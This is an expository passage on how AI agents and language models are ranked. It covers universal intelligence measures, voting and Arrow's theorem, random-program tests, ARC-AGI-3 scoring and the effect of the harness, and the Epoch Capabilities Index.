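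A fixed exam has the same weakness, since someone who has memorised the answers can get full marks without understanding the questions. The argument doesn't extend to environments that involve chance. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) prove that for each measure in a broad class, a single environment reproduces every agent's score exactly. In effect, this environment makes the random draw described in Legg's thesis, using the measure's weights as probabilities, and then behaves like the environment it drew for the rest of the game.

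This class includes universal intelligence, if one rescales the weights to add up to 1. A recording of another agent's actions no longer works, because the agent may face a different environment each time. The mixture still doesn't help anyone choose the weights, which are now the probabilities of drawing each environment.

### Letting the environments vote

Alexander proposes that environments should vote. Each one votes for the agent that earned more reward in it, or for a tie if both earned the same. The obvious way to count the votes is by majority, but majorities can go round in a circle:

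| Environment | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

A beats B in environments 1 and 3, B beats C in environments 1 and 2, and C beats A in environments 2 and 3. If each environment counts as one vote, each agent loses to another by two votes to one, so none can come first. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the preferences of human voters in 1785, and Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues found them among real language models in *Beyond Arrow* (2026).

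Adding up ranks avoids cycles, but it lets the arrival of a new agent reverse the order of two others. Suppose that A beats B in three environments out of five. A's ranks add up to 7 and B's to 8, so A leads, since lower is better. Now a third agent joins, which comes last in the three environments where A won and finishes between B and A in the other two. A's ranks now add up to 9 and B's still add up to 8, so B leads, even though A and B perform exactly as before.

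In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of this kind has some such fault. *Arrow's theorem* applies to a finite group of at least two voters who rank three or more candidates. No method of combining their rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It produces a ranking of all the candidates, with no cycles.
- If every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the combined ranking.
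- The order of two candidates depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No voter is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting can fail the second condition, and adding up ranks fails the fourth. Hibbard's machine comes close to having a dictator.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to methods that use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. A weighted average always produces a ranking without cycles, because it gives each agent a single number. In the table, equal weights give all three agents an average of 0.6.

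The theorem is also a smaller problem for a particular set of tests than for a general method. Gordienko and colleagues point out that benchmark designers don't need a method that works for every possible combination of rankings, since the rankings they get may follow a pattern. One such pattern is *single-peakedness*, which rules out cycles in majority voting. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be put in a line, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, the smallest model might rank highest on speed, the largest on accuracy, and one in between on some third measure.

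The agents in the table can't be arranged in such a line. Of any three models in a line, the middle one is never last on any measure, but A, B and C each come last in one environment. Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures for single-peakedness in a large language-model benchmark with 57 subjects. In 1,426 of them, about 41%, every subject had the pattern. A tester can check for single-peakedness before deciding how to combine the results.

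### What changes with infinitely many voters

There are infinitely many environments, so Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out Alexander's election. He uses a result that Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann published in 1972, which shows that an infinite electorate can meet the other conditions without a dictator. Their solution requires deciding which sets of environments are large enough to win an election. The collection of winning sets is an *ultrafilter* if it follows these rules:

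- The empty set doesn't win.
- A winning set still wins if more environments join it.
- If two sets both win, the environments that belong to both also form a winning set.
- For every set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others wins.

An ultrafilter is *free* if no environment wins on its own, which means that there is no dictator.

Alexander says that A is more intelligent than B if the environments where A earns more form a winning set. Any two agents are comparable, because exactly one of three sets is a winning set: the environments that favour A, those that favour B, and those where they tie. The ranking also has no cycles. If A beats B on one winning set and B beats C on another, then A beats C on every environment in both sets, and these shared environments also form a winning set. The environments shared by two majorities may not form a majority. In the table,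 the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C share only environment 1.

The method therefore gives a total order of all deterministic agents, but nobody can use it. Mathematicians have proved that free ultrafilters exist, but also that nobody can give a concrete example of one. If A does better in every even-numbered environment and B in every odd-numbered one, the ultrafilter must contain one of these two sets of environments, but the rules don't determine which. Different ultrafilters can therefore rank the two agents differently. Alexander sees this as a strength, because different ultrafilters may measure different types of intelligence. But the ranking now depends on the choice of ultrafilter instead of the choice of reference machine.

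The rules can also fail to reward an agent for having broader skills. Alexander describes a team that acts as A if its first observation is an even number and as B if it is odd. Suppose that A is excellent in the even environments and hopeless in the odd ones, while B is the reverse. The team is excellent in both, yet Alexander proves that the rules rank it exactly equal to one of its members. If the even environments decide the ranking, the team ties with A, and its success in the odd ones does not raise its rank. A measure of general intelligence ought to give some credit for that success.

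A free ultrafilter contains no finite set of environments, so the results in any finite number of them have no effect on the ranking. An agent could beat another on every test anyone ever ran and still rank below it. If there are only finitely many environments, every ultrafilter has a dictator, so Alexander's method compares agents in just one environment.

### Should the margin count?

In Alexander's election, beating another agent in some environment by 10,000 units of reward counts no more than beating it by 0.00001. He compares this to chess ratings, which depend on who won and not on how easily. He defends this by noting that every environment has a counterpart that is identical except that all its rewards are 10,000 times as large. An agent faces the same problem in both, so it is hard to see why the second should count for more.

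Changing the units can indeed reverse an average. Suppose that two environments have equal weight:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Environment 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Average after halving the rewards in environment 1 | 0.3 | 0.325 |

Suppose agent A has a higher average reward than agent B across several environments. Halving the rewards in environment 1 can put B ahead, even though both agents act as before. This has the same effect on the order as halving the environment's weight, so anyone who averages rewards has to choose units as well as weights. Legg and Hutter's limit on total reward doesn't fix the units, because an environment's rewards can add up to less than the limit.

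The argument is weaker when the environments already have a common unit. If every test consists of 100 puzzles of similar difficulty, a score of 90 against 10 is better evidence that two agents differ than a score of 51 against 50, but a vote treats both results the same. A tester with a fixed set of tests can state the unit and take the size of the margins into account. Without a common unit, it is safer to check whether the ranking stays the same when the scale changes.

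Counting margins also allows better members to form a worse team. Suppose that A earns 0.4 in even environments and 1.0 in odd ones, B earns the reverse, and two mediocre agents earn 0.5 everywhere. A and B each average 0.7, but a team that acts as A in even environments and as B in odd ones averages 0.4, while a team of the two mediocre agents averages 0.5. Alexander proves that this can't happen in his election. It is a weak objection to averages, though, because the team does badly only by using each member in the environments where that member earns less.

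### Punishments and attitudes to risk

Punishments create another choice, which Alexander illustrates with an agent that quits while it is ahead. Take any agent, and make a copy that stops once its total reward reaches 1. Stopping earns no further reward or punishment. If environments never punish, the copy can never end up with more than the original, so it can't be the more intelligent of the two. If they do punish, the original may lose what it has gained:

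| | Original | Copy that stops at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Environment 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1 |

Someone who cares only about the average will rank the original first, while someone who wants to be sure of avoiding a loss will prefer the copy. Alexander concludes that the ranking should depend on how risk-averse we are, and he expects this to be only one of many hidden choices behind any comparison of intelligence. In his method, the choice of ultrafilter has to settle all of them.

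When an agent can stop, it also matters where zero is on the reward scale. Alexander and Hutter give the example of a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, which nobody should quit. If every payment were a dollar lower, everybody should quit at once. An agent that can't stop has no reason to behave differently after the change, because the change doesn't affect how its choices compare.

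A defender of averages can reply that rewards should already reflect how much each outcome matters. If losing 2 matters more than gaining 5, the designer should have made the punishment larger. This reply works when one person sets all the rewards for one purpose. It is harder to apply to a ranking meant to suit everyone, because people differ in how much they fear losses.

Removing punishments from a fixed set of tests makes quitting pointless, but the ranking can still depend on how a tester weighs risk. One agent may earn 0.5 on each of two tests while another earns 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Their averages are the same, but a tester who needs an agent that never fails completely has good reason to prefer the first agent.

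## Experiments that rank agents in unfamiliar environments

To rank real agents, a tester has to choose environments, decide how much each counts and how many turns to play, and run the agents. Nobody should have built the agents for these environments. Pereyda and Holder (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Quotient (AIQ)*, give the example of OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota at a superhuman level under fixed conditions. Once the public could play against it, people beat it with simple tricks that a human player would easily have adapted to.

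### Random programs as environments

Shane Legg and Joel Veness turned universal intelligence into a test that a computer can run. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, they estimate an agent's score from a random sample of environments.

They generate each program by choosing bits at random until they reach its end. Each extra bit halves a program's chance of appearing, just as it halves the weight in Legg and Hutter's formula, so the estimate needs no further weights:

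estimated score = total reward over all sampled programs ÷ number of programs

This avoids having to find the shortest program for an environment. If several programs produce the same environment, each adds to that environment's chance of appearing, so its weight is somewhat higher than in Legg and Hutter's formula.

The reference machine is BF, a programming language with eight instructions for moving along a tape of memory cells, changing the numbers in them, reading, writing and looping. On each turn, the environment's program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments can involve chance. They discarded programs that lack a read or write instruction, and programs that need more than 1,000 steps in any turn, some of which would run for ever.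 About 90% of programs stay within the limit.

Each program runs twice, the second time with all its rewards reversed, like the mirror-image environments in the fifth section. An agent that can learn which actions are rewarded will earn reward in both versions, while an agent that acts at random has an expected score of zero.

Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent:

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
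|---|---|
| Random | Picks any action with equal probability |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the best average reward so far, and ignores observations |
| Q(0) | Learns how much each action is worth after each observation, including the reward it leads to later |
| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also gives credit for a reward to earlier actions |
| HLQ(λ) | Resembles Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
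| MC-AIXI | Approximates AIXI by learning to predict the environment and simulating possible futures |

In trials of 100,000 turns, the scores rose in the order of the table, from Random at zero to MC-AIXI at the top. Every agent faced 10,000 sampled programs except MC-AIXI, which needs far more computation. Legg and Veness expected this order of scores, and it confirms part of the informal ranking that Legg and Hutter had argued for. But Legg and Veness first searched for the settings at which each agent did best on this test, so their ranking compares well-tuned agents. The default settings might produce a different ranking.

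Shorter trials lowered every score, because the agents had less time to learn. MC-AIXI also fell in the ranking, while the other agents kept their order. Its detailed model of the environment takes a long time to learn, so it is like the explorer in the fourth section, who overtakes the settler only if the game lasts long enough. Legg and Veness tried to make a version of MC-AIXI that also scored highly in short trials, but failed.

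Other settings mattered less. The results changed little when tape cells could hold 2, 10 or 20 different symbols instead of 5, when programs wrote the observation before the reward, or when programs had more computing time per turn. The test could also compare versions of a single agent. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations per turn consistently raised its score, but letting it learn larger models seemed to stop helping beyond a certain size.

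All these variations use the same basic machine. Nearly 40% of the usable programs in the sample had ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found those with fewer than five uninteresting. By about 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to them. The ranking applies to a precisely defined population of environments, but it is hard to say what ability an agent needs to do well in them.

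### People and a simple learner on the same test

One way to check an intelligence test is to give it to two agents whose ranking hardly anyone disputes. In 2011, Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave people and a Q-learning program the same interactive test. As Legg and Veness describe it, each environment had only 3, 6 or 9 randomly connected states, and reward and punishment moved among them along a fixed random path. The researchers measured an environment's complexity by how much gzip, a file-compression program, could shrink its description.

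The people did no better than the program, a basic table learner of the kind that came in the middle of Legg and Veness's ranking. People can hold conversations, cook and find their way around a strange city, none of which a table learner can do, so the result is better evidence about the test than about who is more intelligent. Legg and Veness suspect that the environments' simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. The environments also have at most nine states, so the program can fill its table of results quickly and its main weakness hardly matters.

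The test can be free of bias towards any species and still provide little evidence about which agent would cope better elsewhere. Because the connections between states are random, people can't use what they know about objects, space and other people. This arguably removes an unfair human advantage, but it may also make the test unsuitable for comparing people with learning programs, even if it ranks the programs correctly against each other, as Legg and Veness's test seems to.

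### Locating tests by complexity and similarity

Pereyda and Holder object that random sampling seldom produces a complex environment, and that the individual programs have too little meaning to show what an agent is good at. They propose starting from existing tests instead, and measuring how complex each test is and how much it differs from the others. Their measure is also abbreviated AIQ.

They define a test's complexity by finding the length of the shortest agent that can reach each level of performance from 0 to 1, then averaging these lengths. If a 20-bit agent can reach any score up to 0.5 on a game, and any higher score requires a 100-bit agent, the game's complexity is 60 bits. This is close to the weighting by difficulty that Legg considered in his thesis.

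Pereyda and Holder then place the tests in a space. A test's distance from the origin is its complexity, and dissimilar tests lie in different directions. An agent's performance pulls each point back towards the origin, and its score is the volume of the shape that the points enclose. Suppose there are two tests with nothing in common, each with a complexity of 4, and that they form a triangle with the origin:

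| Agent | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average | Area of triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| Even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Uneven | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The uneven agent has a higher average than the even one but a smaller area, because area increases with breadth. A developer also gains little by excelling at many versions of the same task, because a test that nearly duplicates another lies in almost the same direction and adds hardly any area.

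Nobody can compute the shortest agent for a test, so the practical version needs a substitute. Pereyda and Holder suggest using the same general design of agent for every test and shrinking it by a fixed procedure. They warn that a badly chosen design could make the measurements highly inaccurate, so this choice matters much as the choice of reference machine did. They also don't know how many dimensions the space has, although research on human abilities suggests 8 to 10 and perhaps as many as 20. They tried their measures on simple domains whose complexity and similarity they already knew, and left large-scale tasks and the most capable AI systems to future work. The framework is a way to design a better set of tests, but it can't yet rank the strongest systems.

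### Games without instructions

The largest recent experiment of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, designed the benchmark to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Unlike his earlier ARC puzzles, the games come with no examples of what to do.

As the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The instructions tell AI models only that they are playing a game, that their goal is to win, and how to send their moves. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter. Every game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that shows how the game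 works. Later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

The designers avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green meaning "go". Like the earlier ARC puzzles, the games require only basic knowledge that people seem to have from birth. The designers also checked that the games differed enough from each other. If one program could solve two games and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games probably had too much in common. To make sure that players couldn't beat later levels by luck, the designers ran random players for up to a million steps on every level after the first.

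Ten members of the public then tried each game at a testing centre in San Francisco. The foundation kept only games that at least two people completed on their first attempt. In all, 486 people tried 414 candidate games. The final benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private games for testing companies' models, and 55 fully private games for a competition. The last two sets are harder than the public one and deliberately different from it.

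The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people out of ten finished each one. A typical person might not be able to finish them all.

### Turning moves into a score

A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends both on how many levels an agent solves and on how many actions it uses. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who solved it. If the number of people is even, it is the higher of the two middle values. The level score compares this baseline with the agent's own count:

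level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that uses twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that uses ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, because the score for a game multiplies each level score by the number of the level:

game score = sum of (level number × level score) ÷ sum of all level numbers

The score for a game also can't exceed the share of the weight that belongs to completed levels, so an agent can't make up for unsolved levels by being very fast on the others. The final score is the average over all games. Here is an imaginary agent that gets stuck on the fifth of six levels:

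| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Level number × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 30 | 50 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 40 | Not solved | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 50 | Not reached | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.19 and the level numbers to 21, so the agent scores about 25% on this game. Another agent that solved all six levels with twice as many actions as people would also score 25%. The score alone doesn't distinguish the first agent, which understands the early levels well but can't go further, from the second, which understands the whole game but wastes moves.

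ARC-AGI-3 counts only moves in the game as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a system is not penalized for thinking between moves, however long it takes. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how efficiently a system uses experience, but not how efficiently it uses time or computation. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows the score and the cost of each run on separate axes, which avoids the problems of dividing one by the other.

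The human baseline is high because it leaves out everyone who failed to solve a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the game logs to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. A model that scored 60% on those games would therefore be below the baseline but above the average tester.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

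The April 2026 version of the *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that frontier models scored close to zero at release. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%, GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and Grok-4.20 at 0.10%. These differences are too small to rank the four models with any confidence. Solving only the first level of one six-level game, as efficiently as people do, would add about 0.09 percentage points to a model's average over 55 games. That is about Grok's whole score, and about half the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

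By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same semi-private games with the foundation's *Standard harness*. A *harness* is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and context during a test. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model write notes that it can read on later turns.

With a different harness, the *Provider Adapter*, Astra scored 99.9%. This harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it summarises long conversations so that the model can still use what it learned earlier. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers:

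| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different levels of effort. Changing the harness raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 45 at high effort. In the Provider Adapter, effort changed the score by only about three points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. In the Standard harness, Astra did worse with low effort than with none.

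In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games the systems solved, but found that this was no longer true of the best systems.

Astra ranked above the human baseline on actions, but people were much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers received roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

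### Ranking the model or the model with its harness

OpenAI had complained about the official set-up in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. OpenAI found that the harness kept the model's past moves and short notes but deleted its private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation became too long.

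OpenAI changed both settings and ran the public games again. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that Sol now beat Opus 5, which had been well ahead on the official scores. Sol's 38.3% comes from the easier public games and Opus 5's 30.16% from the semi-private ones, so the comparison needs care. The foundation replied that it uses one standard set-up, without any company's special settings, to keep comparisons fair.

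Giving every model the same harness is fair in one sense, but it may hold some models back more than others, just as banning glasses in an exam would lower only some people's marks. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so deleting it could lower their scores more than those of a model that writes longer notes. But letting every company choose its own harness makes it harder to tell whether a better score came from the model or from the engineers.

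The *ARC-AGI-3* paper shows why this worries the foundation. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using three public games. On a variant of another game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On yet another game, the model scored 0% either way. The harness seems to have supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others, so its developers deserve part of the credit for the 97.1%.

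The same objection is weaker against the Provider Adapter, which keeps earlier reasoning and summarises long conversations. OpenAI also uses these general features in its products, and they contain no hints about how to play the games. Astra also did well with them across 55 games that outsiders can't see, not just the ones that inspired the harness. It is reasonable to conclude that Astra could already solve the games and that the Standard harness kept it from doing so consistently.

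A model needs a harness to be a complete agent in Legg and Hutter's sense, because something has to send it the observations and decide which of its earlier reasoning it can see. The benchmark therefore always scores a model together with a harness. Astra with the Standard harness is a different agent from Astra with the Provider Adapter, and a less capable one.

People often still want to rank the models themselves, for example when choosing which one to build a product on. They can compare models under the same harness, or compare each model's best score under any general-purpose harness. The two methods may give different results. With the official set-up, Astra is 32.5 points ahead of Opus 5. But Strands Agents reports that Opus 5 scores 99.95% with its open-source harness, which would close the gap. This is a developer's claim about its own product, and the score probably comes from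 the public games, since *Schema* (2026) notes that the foundation doesn't release the other sets for general academic use.

Comparing one model's best score with another's score in a minimal harness ranks neither the models nor the agents fairly. TNW admits that it did this in its launch coverage when it compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. In the minimal harness, the official scores were 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

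A more informative experiment would run several models in several harnesses. If one model came first in every harness, it would dominate the others over that set, and we could rank it first without choosing a harness. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) uses this kind of design, running four versions of a coding agent on both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The agents play each public game once per round of testing, so a close result could be due to chance.

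Tools also complicate comparisons with people. In a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers didn't even have a notepad. But writing the right program for an unfamiliar game also takes skill. To separate this skill from the advantage of having a computer, researchers could give the same tools to people who can program.

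### How far the rankings extend

A controlled test can establish that one agent did better than another under the same conditions, and repeated runs can show that the difference was unlikely to be luck. Legg and Veness drew their environments at random from a defined population of programs, so they can also estimate, with a margin of error, how well an agent would do on new programs from that population.

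People invented the ARC-AGI-3 games, and the foundation discarded those that too few testers could finish, so the games are not a random sample of any larger population of tasks. This selection favours people, which makes Astra's advantage over the human baseline more impressive. But all the games have fixed rules, clear goals and a small grid, and ARC Prize accepts that they don't represent the real world's complexity and open-endedness. An agent that leads on them may not lead at a task where the goal is vague or the rules change.

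The games may also have been more familiar to the models than the results suggest. The hidden sets prevent a model from memorising answers, but a developer can still train it on thousands of similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this happened with the earlier ARC puzzles, intentionally or not. While solving one of them, Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours using a code that the testers had never given it. The foundation tries to discount gains from specific preparation, but an outsider can't easily tell how much of the rise since March came from better general learning rather than practice on this type of game.

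Provider Adapter scores are now so close to 100% that they can't separate the best systems. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report from November, says that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% and that the foundation confirmed the result. It doesn't say which harness the model used. If it was the Provider Adapter, the improvement on GPT-6 Astra is only 0.1 points.

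TecStudio reports, however, that the new model trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 62 to 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. It tied GPT-6 Astra at 53 on a separate index of coding ability. Some users complained that it repeated steps in long tasks.

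## Rankings drawn from many models' benchmark results

Models compared on ARC-AGI-3 have all played the same games, but developers usually test each new model on whichever benchmarks are current. Two models released three years apart may therefore have few tests in common. Even on a test they share, the older one may score close to 0% or the newer one close to 100%. Statisticians can still put both models on one scale if results from enough other models link the tests.

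### Inferring ability from a table with gaps

Here are three imaginary models, none of which took every test:

| Model | Easy test | Middle test | Hard test | Inferred ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 27% | – | 0 |
| Q | – | 73% | 27% | 20 |
| R | – | – | 73% | 40 |

P and Q both average 50%, but Q took harder tests and scored much higher than P on the one they shared. P and R have no test in common, but we can still compare them because P's results show how much harder the middle test is than the easy one, and Q's show how much harder the hard test is than the middle one.

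The research organisation Epoch AI ranks language models in this way with its Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They give each model an ability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and assume that

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 73%, and one 10 points below it 27%. P is therefore 10 points above the easy test and 10 below the middle one. Q is 10 above the middle test, and so 20 above P. By the same reasoning, R is 40 above P. The formula also predicts the scores missing from the table, such as about 5% for P on the hard test.

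Nobody knows the slopes in advance, and real scores never fit the formula exactly, so Ho and colleagues had a computer adjust all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the squared differences between predicted and actual scores were about as small as possible. Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained only 1,324 scores, so more than four fifths of the table was empty. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because it would have too few links to the rest.

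The results determine only the relative distances between models, so someone has to choose the zero point and the unit. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. On their scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65. The public version of the index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

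### What a gap in points means

*The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November 2026. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so a score 16% higher than GPT-5's does not mean that Fable 5.2 is 16% more capable. Differences between scores are more meaningful, because a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*.

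How much a gap affects scores depends on a test's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The steeper test separates models of similar ability better, but it is useful over a narrower range. For example, Astra and Fable 5.2 are 5 points apart. On a test with a difficulty halfway between them, the formula would predict 45% for Astra and 55% for Fable if the slope were 0.08, and 37% and 63% if it were 0.21.

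Whether equal gaps mean equal differences in ability depends on the formula. Stretching the top of the scale and adjusting every benchmark's curve to match would leave the predicted scores exactly the same. The models would stay in the same order, but the jump from 160 to 170 would no longer equal the jump from 140 to 150. IQ has the same weakness, as discussed in the first section.

Some gaps are also too small to show which model is ahead. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new version of the index that gives each model a range of plausible abilities instead of a single best estimate. Epoch can use these ranges to calculate how likely one model is to be ahead of another. Bogaart and colleagues report that Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. These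 percentages don't account for the risk that the formula is wrong or that the benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability.

Scores can also change after a model's release, because Epoch re-estimates every score whenever new results arrive. Astra's score was 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and had risen to 169 by November. The new method moved the scores of most strong models by only about a point, so the rest of the rise probably came from new data.

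### What a single number hides

Models with the same index score can have very different strengths. In a table that Epoch AI published in 2025, Grok 3 and one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had 138.07 points. On OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition-style maths problems, Grok scored 56% and Claude 36%. Another version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, allowed to think longer before answering, had 142.50 points and scored 78% on the same problems.

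Ho and colleagues looked for patterns in the scores that their formula predicted badly. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which requires understanding images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different skills. They also mention another analyst, who found two main dimensions in nearly the same data. One was close to Ho and colleagues' measure of ability. The other, which the analyst called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and maths.

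Epoch also calculates separate scores for particular fields. As Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains, it keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimates each model's ability again from the benchmarks in one field. A software score of 167 therefore means that a model does as well on software benchmarks as one would expect from a model with 167 points overall. Lee's comparison of Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much this can matter:

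| | General score | Software score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

Astra also set a record in maths, with 170. Someone who needs a model only for software would do better to follow the software ranking, where Fable was ahead. The general ranking depends on how many benchmarks of each kind Epoch includes, and Ho and colleagues think their selection probably leans towards maths and reasoning.

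### Duplicate tests and circular results

A skill can gain weight in a ranking because several benchmarks measure it. In the first section, agent A scored 90 and 60 on two tasks and agent C scored 50 and 95, so A led by 75 to 72.5 with equal weights. If a tester adds an exact copy of task 2, A's average falls to 70 and C's rises to 80, so C leads even though the copy adds no information about either agent. Ho and colleagues concede that the index has the same fault, since splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

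David Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a solution called Nash averaging in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). They imagined a game in which one player picks an agent and wants a high score, while the other picks a task and wants a low one. The task player does best by picking tasks at random with certain probabilities, and these probabilities become the weights. For agents A and C, the weights are 7/15 for task 1 and 8/15 for task 2, which gives both agents a score of 74. If someone adds a copy of task 2, the two copies share the 8/15 and the scores stay the same.

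The weights still depend on which agents take part. Suppose a new agent joins with scores of 70 and 90. The task player now does best with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and A beats C by 78 to 68, although they were tied before.

Balduzzi and colleagues also studied agents that compete directly. *Elo ratings*, which are used in chess, predict the result of a game from the difference between the two players' ratings. If they predict that one program will usually beat a second, and that the second will usually beat a third, they must also predict that the first will usually beat the third. But two versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen, beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so no set of three ratings can correctly predict the winner of all three pairings.

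The Epoch index can't contain a circle either, but the results behind it might. Gordienko and colleagues found circles among language models in another set of results.

### Short-lived leads

The top-ranked model changes often. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led its index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. Many of these changes in first place reflect real progress.

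Other rankings depend on how testers set up the models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a review of OpenAI's next model, points out that Fable led only at its maximum effort setting and that the leading models tied at the setting just below. The change in ranking reflects the amount of computation each model used more than its capability.

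### One factor across many models

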